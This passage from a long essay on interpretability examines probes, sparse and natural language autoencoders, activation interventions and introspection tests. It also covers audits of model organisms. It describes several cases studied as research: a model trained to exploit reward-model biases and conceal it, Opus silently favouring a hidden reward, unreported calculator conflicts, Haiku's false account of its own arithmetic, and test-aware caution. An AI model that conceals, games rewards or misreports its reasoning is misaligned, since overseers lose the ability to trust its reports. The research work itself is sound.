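This is good evidence that an answer can be available long before it appears in the text. It is weaker evidence that the model had settled on that answer, since a probe can predict a choice that is still open to change. The probe also wasn't essential to the finding, because forced answering, a behavioural method, produced an even larger gap of 0.505 on R1's easier questions. But interrupting the model gives it a little more computation, so it might work out the answer only then. The probe avoids this problem by reading activations that were already there. Agreement between the two methods makes it much less likely that either result comes from a flaw in how it was obtained.

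### Sparse autoencoders

A probe detects only the property that someone trained it to detect. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for structure without being told what to find. It rewrites each activation as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in this activation. Training rewards the autoencoder for getting close to h and penalises it for using many features at once. There may be millions of features to choose from, but only a few will be active for a given word.

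Nothing in this training makes the features meaningful to people. Someone has to name each feature afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. For example, a feature that is active for Dallas, Houston and the Alamo gets the label "Texas". People check these labels by using them to predict when the feature will be active in other text, but a label can pass this check by describing something that only tends to accompany what the feature represents. As Chalmers objected, a list of active concepts also leaves out how they fit together.

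### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that expresses a model's activations in sentences. They train two copies of the model being studied. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short English description. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried a lot of information about it.

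The researchers give the verbaliser a fixed prompt with instructions to describe an activation. They scale the activation to a suitable size and insert it into the prompt where a word would normally go. The verbaliser then writes four or five snippets of text. The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one that produced the original activation, plus a final step that converts its own activation into an estimate of the original.

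At first the verbaliser produces nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on descriptions written by another model. They cut passages off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be attending to at each cut. These descriptions were guesses about what was in the activations. The verbaliser learned to produce the descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions.

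The main training then minimises the average error

E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where h is the original activation, z is the description, AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess, and the double bars with the square mean the squared distance between the two. The reconstructor improves by ordinary regression. The verbaliser improves by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to a smaller error. A further penalty keeps its writing close to the style it learned in the warm start.

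The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored every description and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation was therefore still missing. A suspicion that the model was being tested might be a small part of an activation, so even a high score doesn't guarantee that the description would include it.

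In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue in the message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This would have been hard to find with a probe, because nobody would have known to train one for "the user is secretly Russian".

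In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied on that answer, and a separate method for tracing causes inside the model supported this. Words about deception appeared in the descriptions only as the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that it had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

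### How often the descriptions are wrong

The two copies could develop a private code, in which the description looks like English but the reconstructor relies on something else, such as the order of the snippets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. None of these changes reduced the score much. Compressing each description to two or three sentences reduced it more, but also removed information. Overall, they found little evidence of a code.

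False statements were a bigger problem. The researchers ran the verbaliser on ordinary passages and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check each claim about the passage. Many claims were false, and the proportion stayed roughly the same throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the broad theme were right more often than names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the subject.

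Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. The researchers compared the description at the last word of a passage with those at the words just before it, and they now give more weight to claims that recur. However, descriptions from the same verbaliser are not independent evidence, because the same flaw could produce the same error in each one.

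Further training can reduce these errors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, which used the small model Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage of training in which a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. The descriptions became much more accurate. When the researchers applied the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

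Their experiments also show that a description that reconstructs an activation better is not necessarily more useful. They had Qwen answer maths problems immediately, read the activation just before the answer, and checked whether the description mentioned a plausible method of solution. The descriptions got better at this early in training and then got worse, even though reconstruction continued to improve. A description has limited space, and the details that help most to rebuild an activation may not be the ones an auditor wants.

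All the error rates are for claims about the text, because anyone can check those by reading it. No comparable error rates exist for claims such as "the model is planning to mislead the user".

### Whose knowledge is in the description

A verbaliser is itself a language model, so it may add information from its own training that the activation doesn't contain. Suppose a model takes the shortcut from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" without representing Texas. A verbaliser given the activation might detect Dallas, infer Texas from it, and write that the model is thinking about Texas. The description would then attribute the verbaliser's inference to the model.

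Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that this can happen with two earlier methods, Patchscopes and LIT, which do not involve reconstruction. On factual questions that other researchers had used to test such methods, LIT answered 64% correctly from the activations of a small Llama model. The same Llama model also scored 64% when given only the text of the questions. Success on this test therefore didn't show that a method had read anything from the activations beyond what was in the input.

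They then trained a model on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods and board games, which were also invented. A verbaliser that had not learnt these facts correctly identified none of them from the model's activations. When the verbaliser had learnt the facts and the model had not, the two methods gave the "correct" answers between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the question, although an accurate account of the model's activations would have contained none of those facts.

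Another worry is that a verbaliser might only rewrite nearby text. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli et al., 2026) studies activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. More than half of an oracle's training consists of guessing the words before or after a given position. If the text mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle answers that the model is unsure about it, the oracle may have recovered the topic from the text and invented the uncertainty.

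They tested this with pairs of maths problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. From the model's responses they took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur in either case. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same verdict whether or not the problem was complete, and it never correctly identified what was missing. It did better on other tasks, such as detecting that the researchers had nudged a model slightly towards talking like a pirate before any change was visible in the text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) later improved the training in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, but describe the gains in capability as "marginal".

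These results don't necessarily apply to natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an oracle can build a plausible answer around the question it is given, while their verbaliser gets no question. They also train on activations from passages longer than a description can be, so the verbaliser can't copy out the whole passage, though it sometimes quotes parts. They accept that it could still draw conclusions that go beyond the activation.

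The best reply is an experiment that holds both the text and the verbaliser constant. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, made copies of four models and trained each copy to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without ever saying it. They then applied verbalisers built for the original models. These verbalisers had never learnt which copy had which word, and the prompts did not contain the words. At positions where the text was the same for every copy, the descriptions named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time, and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Only the activations differed, so the information must have come from them.

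A comparison like this is worth making whenever someone relies on a description. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the work by Jakkli and colleagues, recommends that evaluations also include a run in which the oracle receives no activations. If the answers are just as good, the activations weren't contributing. When the researchers asked about topics that Chinese models censor, an oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them.

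### Identifying a state and describing its role

A description may be wrong about what an activation does even if its information really comes from that activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't detect this kind of mistake. Their example is a description of a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", followed by the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. They call the first part an identifying clause, because it picks out the state, and the second a characterising clause, because it makes a claim about what the state is for.

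Suppose the reconstructor needs only the identifying clause, and its error with that clause is 0.15. The error stays the same if someone adds the remark about softening bad news, or replaces that remark with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. Training would therefore not favor the true remark over the false one, or over no remark at all. But the three descriptions lead to very different predictions. If the state really softens bad news, suppressing it should make the model blunter.

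This is a limiting case. Šekrst and Geld accept that the wording of a characterising clause will often affect the reconstruction, but they reply that the score then depends on how the words change the reconstruction, not on whether the clause is true. A false clause that leads to the same reconstruction as a true one gets the same score. For example, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas. Only the first gives any hint of how a model might get from Dallas to Austin, but both would get the same score if the reconstructor needed only the reference to Texas.

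The reconstruction score depends only on the activation and its description, so it doesn't measure the activation's role in the model, which depends on what later layers do with it. If a developer retrained only the layers after the one that the autoencoder reads, the activation at that layer for any given text would stay the same, and so would the score of every description, but the activation's effect on the answer might be completely different.

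When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions, losing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than losing a false one. This might suggest that the score indirectly rewards truth. Šekrst and Geld respond that these were all claims about the text, and that false claims related to the text also helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones did. A score that rewards closeness to the text would produce this pattern. The effect was also too noisy to verify individual claims.

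Denamganaï (2026) proves a more general version of the argument in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. If two words, say "reward" and "penalty", were swapped in every description and swapped back before the reconstructor read them, every reconstruction would be unchanged, but a person reading the swapped descriptions would believe the opposite of what the originals meant. So no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. Such a swap is unlikely in practice because training began with a warm start in ordinary English, not because the score is high.

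Denamganaï also measured how much the descriptions help a reader, using Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. A language model acting as the reader had to pick the true summary of a conversation from a set in which the others had one or two details changed. The baseline was the reader's score with mismatched evidence, and the measure was how much of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score the reader closed. If the baseline were 50% and the reader scored 56%, for instance, it would have closed 6 of the 50 points, or 12%. The reader closed 12% of the gap for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when given the descriptions, compared with 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better for working out which conversation an activation came from, which fits the view that they are more reliable for identifying states than for characterising them.

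Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes, forming a hypothesis and testing it by other means, as they did with the Russian replies. They never treated reconstruction as proof. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, was less careful and described a method that "does speak for itself". Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will read a description as testimony, or treat the absence of an incriminating one as proof of innocence.

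They also argue that the recommended tests are unavailable where they matter most, since nobody has an independent record of a released model's hidden goals. This seems too pessimistic. An auditor can test a description without already knowing the right answer, by working out what the model would do if the description were true. If a description attributes a reply to the wish to soften bad news, the auditor can check how the model replies when the news is good. Šekrst and Geld themselves suggest testing a sample of characterising clauses by altering the state, and marking the rest as hypotheses. They would also publish the error rate for checkable claims and assume that the uncheckable ones are at least as unreliable.

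### The claims that a reading can support

Reading a model's activations can support a claim about what information they contained at a particular time, such as information about a secret word when the model began its reply. This evidence is strong if the method works on new kinds of examples and clearly outperforms someone who has only the text. Even then, it doesn't establish whether the model believed what it represented or had merely accepted it for the moment.

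Failing to find information in a model's activations is much weaker evidence than finding it. The probes that read DeepSeek-R1's answers so early combined activations from many positions in the text. According to Goodfire, the best of these averaged about 88% accuracy on the easier questions, while probes that used one position at a time never got above 32%, with 25% expected by chance. A researcher who had tried only the simpler probes might have concluded that the activations didn't contain the answer.

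Activation readings help show how a model reached its answer mainly by revealing timing, because a cause has to come before its effect. If R1's answer can be read from its activations before it writes any steps, those steps can't have first produced the answer, though they may have confirmed it. Finding Texas in the activations before Austin is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, since Texas could be active without contributing to it.

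In one experiment, a reading of activations did provide evidence about a cause. Denamganaï changed the prompt to test which of models' answers a hint had caused. A probe trained on the results could tell these answers from the others using the activations. The natural language descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a reader who had only the descriptions recovered little of this information. The probe succeeded because its labels came from the hint test, which had already established the cause.

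## Evidence from changing a model's activations

A hint test changes the prompt to find out what caused an answer. Researchers can also keep the prompt the same and change an activation. For example, while a model answers the question about Dallas, they can replace its representation of Texas with one of California and see whether it then answers "Sacramento".

### How an intervention works

A researcher runs the model on a prompt, x, and records how likely each answer is. The researcher then runs it again on the same prompt, but replaces an activation h at one layer and token with another activation, h′, and lets the later layers carry on as usual. The effect on an answer a is

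effect = p(a | x, with h replaced by h′) − p(a | x).

Suppose that replacing Texas with California in a model's activations raises the probability of "Sacramento" from 1% to 80% and lowers that of "Austin" from 90% to 5%. The rise is better evidence than the fall, even though it is slightly smaller, because almost any damage to a model makes the right answer less likely, but very few changes would make it name California's capital in particular.

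The new activation can come from a run on a different prompt, such as the question about Oakland. Researchers can also add a chosen direction to the existing activation, which is called steering, or suppress some of its features. In each case, they need a control intervention, a comparable change that should not have the predicted effect if the hypothesis is right. A common choice is to add a random direction of the same length. If that raised the probability of "Sacramento" from 1% to 2%, disturbing the model in general could explain only one of the 79 percentage points.

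In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chain of thought draws on the same concepts as a direct answer. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features that were active when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning in writing. Removing the features on both lists made the direct answer less likely. Removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect, even when the overall size of the change to the activations was the same. Comparing the lists without intervening would have revealed very little about causes, because cases where the features matched more closely than the median had an above-median effect only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

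### From Dallas to Sacramento

Before changing a model's activations, researchers need some idea of which ones matter. A list of active features doesn't provide this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that such a list describes activations in isolation, while many behaviours come from components working together across layers.

Lindsey and colleagues drew attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of a model's neurons do several unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a substitute for the neurons, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a single prompt, an attribution graph shows which of these features strengthened or weakened which others, and how they contributed to the output. The researchers removed from the graph the features that contributed little, grouped similar ones by hand and gave each group a label such as "Texas" or "say a capital".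 They settled the labels before measuring the effect of any intervention, so the results could not influence the labels.

The prompt was an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, the shortcut a sceptic would suspect.

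The graph was a hypothesis about Haiku, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features that had been active for a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

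During the intervention, the prompt still said Dallas, so a model that relied only on a stored shortcut for each city would have answered "Austin". Asking about Oakland instead would not have ruled out such shortcuts, because the model could have stored one for Oakland too.

The experiment doesn't show how much the original answer depended on the Texas features. The researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features, and a strong enough signal might override a shortcut that normally contributes most to the answer. They needed stronger signals when the replacement was not a US state. In another experiment, which made Haiku give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, they had to activate the synonym features at six times their natural strength. Results like these show that the model can use a particular route to an answer, but they are weaker evidence of how much that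 route contributes when the activations are left unchanged.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. This suggests that Haiku did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme.

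When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, Haiku wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". They then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In the carrot poem, the same kind of change worked only at the line break. This counts against the idea that the inserted features just made Haiku more likely to say a certain word at any time.

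This experiment is good evidence for a claim about when Haiku chooses a rhyme, which would be hard to test without looking inside the model. An investigator could stop the model at the line break and ask how the next line will end, but the question might lead the model to choose a word. The experiment doesn't show that Haiku always plans its rhymes. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they studied, either because their method missed some or because Haiku sometimes improvises.

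### Carrying the one

Addition is the clearest case of a model describing its own reasoning wrongly. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59, it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, Haiku said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

The attribution graph instead shows two parallel routes, and nothing in it corresponds to carrying a 1. One route estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a sum near 92. The other deals only with the last digits. It contains a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and this feature promotes answers ending in 5, as if Haiku had memorised that entry in an addition table. Together, the routes give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

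This would be very difficult to discover from what Haiku writes, because both methods give the right answer and its explanation is the one most people would give. Even a mistake might not reveal the method, since someone who forgot to carry would answer 85, and so would a model that got the last digit right but estimated the size too low.

Haiku probably learnt to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while it learnt to add through a separate process. Its explanation is therefore a plausible description of how people add. It resembles the reasons Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave for choosing a pair of stockings, except that researchers could also see how Haiku had added the numbers.

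The evidence that the account is false is strong but incomplete. The graph leaves out part of Haiku's computation, so Haiku may do some carrying that the method failed to detect. The researchers tested the last-digit feature on a different prompt, a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count up from 1959. Haiku predicted the year 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. This result makes it much more likely that the feature also supplies the last digit in 36 + 59.

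In another example, the misleading text was a chain of thought. Haiku had to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph suggested that it had worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5, and suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made it less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Haiku's reasoning led to the new answer. Changing the suggestion is an ordinary hint test, but suppressing features also gives evidence of how the suggestion led to the answer.

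### Editing a description

Researchers can also intervene by rewriting the English description that a natural language autoencoder gives of an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to repeat the rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. They took the description of the activation at the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, subtracted one from the other to get a difference Δ, and replaced the original activation h with

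h + α‖h‖Δ/‖Δ‖,

where the double bars mean length and α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also tried substituting the rebuilt activation for the original one. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

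Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the intervention may simply have made that word more likely. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers told Opus in a system prompt that even numbers would earn a small reward, then asked it for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the resulting difference at a single token of the prompt. Opus gave odd numbers much more often, and steering with random directions had a smaller effect. Because the edit changed only that word, it could not have worked by promoting a word that Opus then repeated.

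In this experiment, small changes to the prompt affected how often Opus gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the result through Anthropic's public service. The result is evidence about what happened in one artificial setting, not about a stable tendency of the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the description had captured what Opus believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state helped cause the choice of number, but argue that it might represent the instructions or be a disposition towards certain outputs, either of which would respond to the edit in the same way. Researchers could also ask Opus "Which numbers earn a reward?" after making the same edit. If the edit changed the answer, the state would be more than a tendency to output even numbers, but it might still represent what the prompt said without Opus believing it.

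### Planting a concept

Researchers can check a model's reports about its own internal state by adding a known concept to its activations and asking whether it detects the change. Lindsey (2026) did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He got a direction for "bread", for example, by recording a model's activation for "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activation for the same request about other words. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

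At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 both detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept, because otherwise it might have inferred the injection from an unexpected word in its own output. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

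To test whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say yes any more often. He also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought because this let it talk about bread. He invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18%.

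Lindsey set four conditions for introspection. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, instead of just turning a tendency to say "bread" into words. The experiments provide good evidence for the first three conditions in the successful trials, but only indirect evidence for the last.

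*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up study, examined how models with public weights detect disturbances to their activations. It reports that in Google's Gemma 3 27B, certain features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that normally lead the model to answer no. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. A model could therefore be right that something had disturbed its activations but wrong about what it was. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) takes a similar view.

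Training also affects what models report. Before assistant training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not one had occurred, so its reports carried no information. After that training, it made no false claims but missed most injections. When the researchers suppressed the activation direction that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false claims rose from zero to 7.3%. A model's denial that it noticed anything may therefore partly reflect a trained habit of denying that it has internal states.

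Lindsey also found that an injection could change a model's account of its intentions. He made Opus 4.1 appear to have answered "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Its reply was normally that the word was an accident. If he had injected "bread" into its activations before the word appeared, its reply was that the answer was intended. This resembles choice blindness experiments, in which people defended a photograph they had not chosen. Opus's replies evidently depended on something internal and were not just stories invented from the text, but researchers had inserted the internal content.

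These results show that a model's self-report can depend on the state it describes, but usually doesn't. They come from artificial disturbances that models don't encounter in normal use. Even in a successful trial, researchers can check only whether the model detected the disturbance and named the concept correctly. If the model adds that the thought felt intrusive or unusually vivid, it may be making that up.

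### Training a model to predict interventions

The results of interventions can also serve as correct answers when training models to describe themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) repeatedly replaced part of Qwen3-8B's activation for one sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of", with the corresponding part for another, such as "Rome is the capital of". They then trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether each replacement would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be.

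The trained copy got both parts right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for a Llama model with the same training and 5% for Qwen without the training. The gap between the copy and Llama was larger, at 83% against 58%, when the task was to predict how removing a hint would change Qwen's answer. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has some privileged access to its own computations. But the copy was predicting the original Qwen's behaviour rather than its own, and it may have done better mainly because its activations had a similar format. In related experiments, models whose activations were more like the target's also explained it better.

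These self-descriptions have an advantage over Haiku's account of addition because anyone with access to the model can carry out the intervention and see whether the prediction was right. But more than a third of the predictions about replaced activations were wrong, so the self-descriptions could not substitute for the experiments. Li and colleagues say that people should always check such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

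### More than one explanation that works

An attribution graph describes a substitute model that only approximates the original. The graphs also treat the model's attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain why Haiku attended to the user's suggestion about the cosine. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

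Interventions make up for some of this. As Šekrst and Geld point out, Haiku itself, not the substitute, answered "Sacramento", and if the substitute had misrepresented Haiku's computation, its predictions would probably have failed. But some checks are less independent than others. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to effects on the model's output, because their method makes some effects on other features agree with the graph automatically.

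A deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) studied tiny networks that compute simple logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could instead check whether only the left input is 1 or only the right one is. The two methods always give the same output but use different intermediate results.

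Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in one such network, meaning parts of the network that could do the whole job alone. Each circuit had an average of about 536 possible interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000. The researchers also took two methods the network might be using and searched for places in it where interventions had exactly the effects each method predicted. Both methods passed, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

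These networks are far smaller than a language model, and training them on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations. But the problem remained in a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits. Having many explanations may not matter to an engineer who only needs one that predicts and controls what the network does, but it's less satisfying if the question is which of two methods the network used.

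In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation between a network's activations and the steps of a proposed method can be as complicated as the researcher likes, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any method. They also did this in practice using language models with random weights, which could not work out who receives the milk in sentences like the one about John and Mary. With a complicated enough translation, every intervention on these models still had the effect that the proposed method predicted.

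The translation plays much the same role as the function that turned pictures into propositions in Anderson's mimicry argument. It can account for so much of a successful result that the result is no evidence about the network. Allowing only simple translations avoids this problem, and for a similar reason Putnam required that the code for reading X-worlders' brain waves be simple. But models may store some information in complicated ways, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

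This objection applies less to the Dallas experiment than to some others. The researchers took the California features from a separate prompt, rather than adjusting a complicated translation until Haiku answered "Sacramento". The claim that Haiku used Texas is also broad. Several circuits might differ in their details but all include a step that identifies the state Dallas is in, and the claim would hold whichever of them Haiku used. A claim about the exact sequence of steps would be much harder to defend.

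### What the output contributes

In all of these experiments, researchers changed something inside a model and judged the result by what the model wrote or how likely it was to write particular text. The evidence is therefore partly behavioural, which creates difficulties both for people who think only behaviour can verify claims about reasoning and for people who think internal evidence is enough.

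Although "Sacramento" is an output, it supports the claim about Texas only because the researchers knew which activations they had changed. A person who saw just the prompt and the answer would conclude that Haiku had made a mistake about geography. Someone who accepts only behavioural evidence could define behaviour more broadly, to include how a model would respond if someone altered its activations. But the evidence would then include descriptions of the model's internal states, so the restriction to behaviour would exclude very little.

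Interventions can also distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same answer to every prompt. Suppose two models always agree when asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, but one first works out the state while the other looks up the city in a table. Replacing the first model's representation of Texas with that of California should change its answers for Dallas, Lubbock and El Paso together. The second model has a separate entry for each city, so it has no shared representation of Texas to replace.

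The view that internal evidence suffices also has a problem. Researchers found Texas features in Haiku's activations, but they needed the change in its answer to show that Haiku used them. Researchers can observe some effects without looking at the output. For example, suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, which shows that one internal pattern affects another. But researchers labelled those patterns by looking at the text that activates them, and a chain of causes explains an answer only if it leads to that answer.

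In principle, a model's weights determine everything it would do under any intervention, so a person who had them would need nothing else. But to find out what the model would do under a particular intervention, that person would have to calculate its output with the change in place, which amounts to doing the experiment.

Interventions also share a weakness with behavioural tests, because researchers can try them on only a limited number of prompts. They are most useful in combination with other evidence. Suppose the developer whose probe signalled suspicion of a test in 30 transcripts where the model wrote nothing about tests now suppresses the pattern that the probe detects. If the model becomes less cautious in those cases, and a random change of the same size doesn't have this effect, the developer has good reason to think that the pattern contributes to the caution. The pattern could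 still represent stilted wording instead of suspicion. To find out, the developer would need to use naturally worded prompts that reveal the test in some other way, and check whether the pattern appears and whether suppressing it has the same effect.

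## Comparisons of behavioural and internal methods on the same models

An intervention can show that a pattern inside a model affects its output, but not whether an investigator could have learnt as much from behaviour alone. To find out, researchers need to try behavioural and internal methods on the same model and know the right answer in advance. They therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait, and test which methods let an investigator find it.

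### A model that exploited its reward model

Samuel Marks and colleagues held a contest of this kind in 2025. They first trained a model on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The biases included a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the hidden trait, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

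According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this task relied crucially on access to the training data. When Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI auditors, the auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model but failed with one whose training data left out the invented study. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for the incriminating documents.

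Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the contest again in 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. It could talk to the audited model in every run, and in some runs it also had a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (which describes activations in English) or a search tool for the training data. This time both autoencoders learnt only from general text, but the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already encoded some knowledge of the invented study. To win, the auditor had to establish that the model had learnt about its biases as a documented phenomenon, rather than just list its odd habits.

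Anthropic reports that auditors without the training data succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It revealed features for particular biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but nothing that connected them.

Auditors did not find significantly more odd habits with the natural language autoencoder than without it. In a typical successful case, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of its activations and found references to known reward-model biases. Conversation was enough to discover the behaviour, and the activations helped explain it.

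This is good evidence that internal access can add something, but the researchers had an advantage an ordinary auditor would lack. They read a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders applied to a later layer often produced text about specific biases but never about reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for internal evidence, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it.

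Internal access was not always useful. When the auditors could search the early training text, which contained the invented study, they often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately. The natural language autoencoder gave them no benefit. Auditors that could also search the later training data did worse, because they mostly looked there. The autoencoder did help those auditors.

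### Secrets that a prompt can draw out

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to keep three types of secret. Some models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another followed instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but would not reveal what the instructions said. Others gave advice suited to a woman, or to a man, while denying that they knew the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess each secret.

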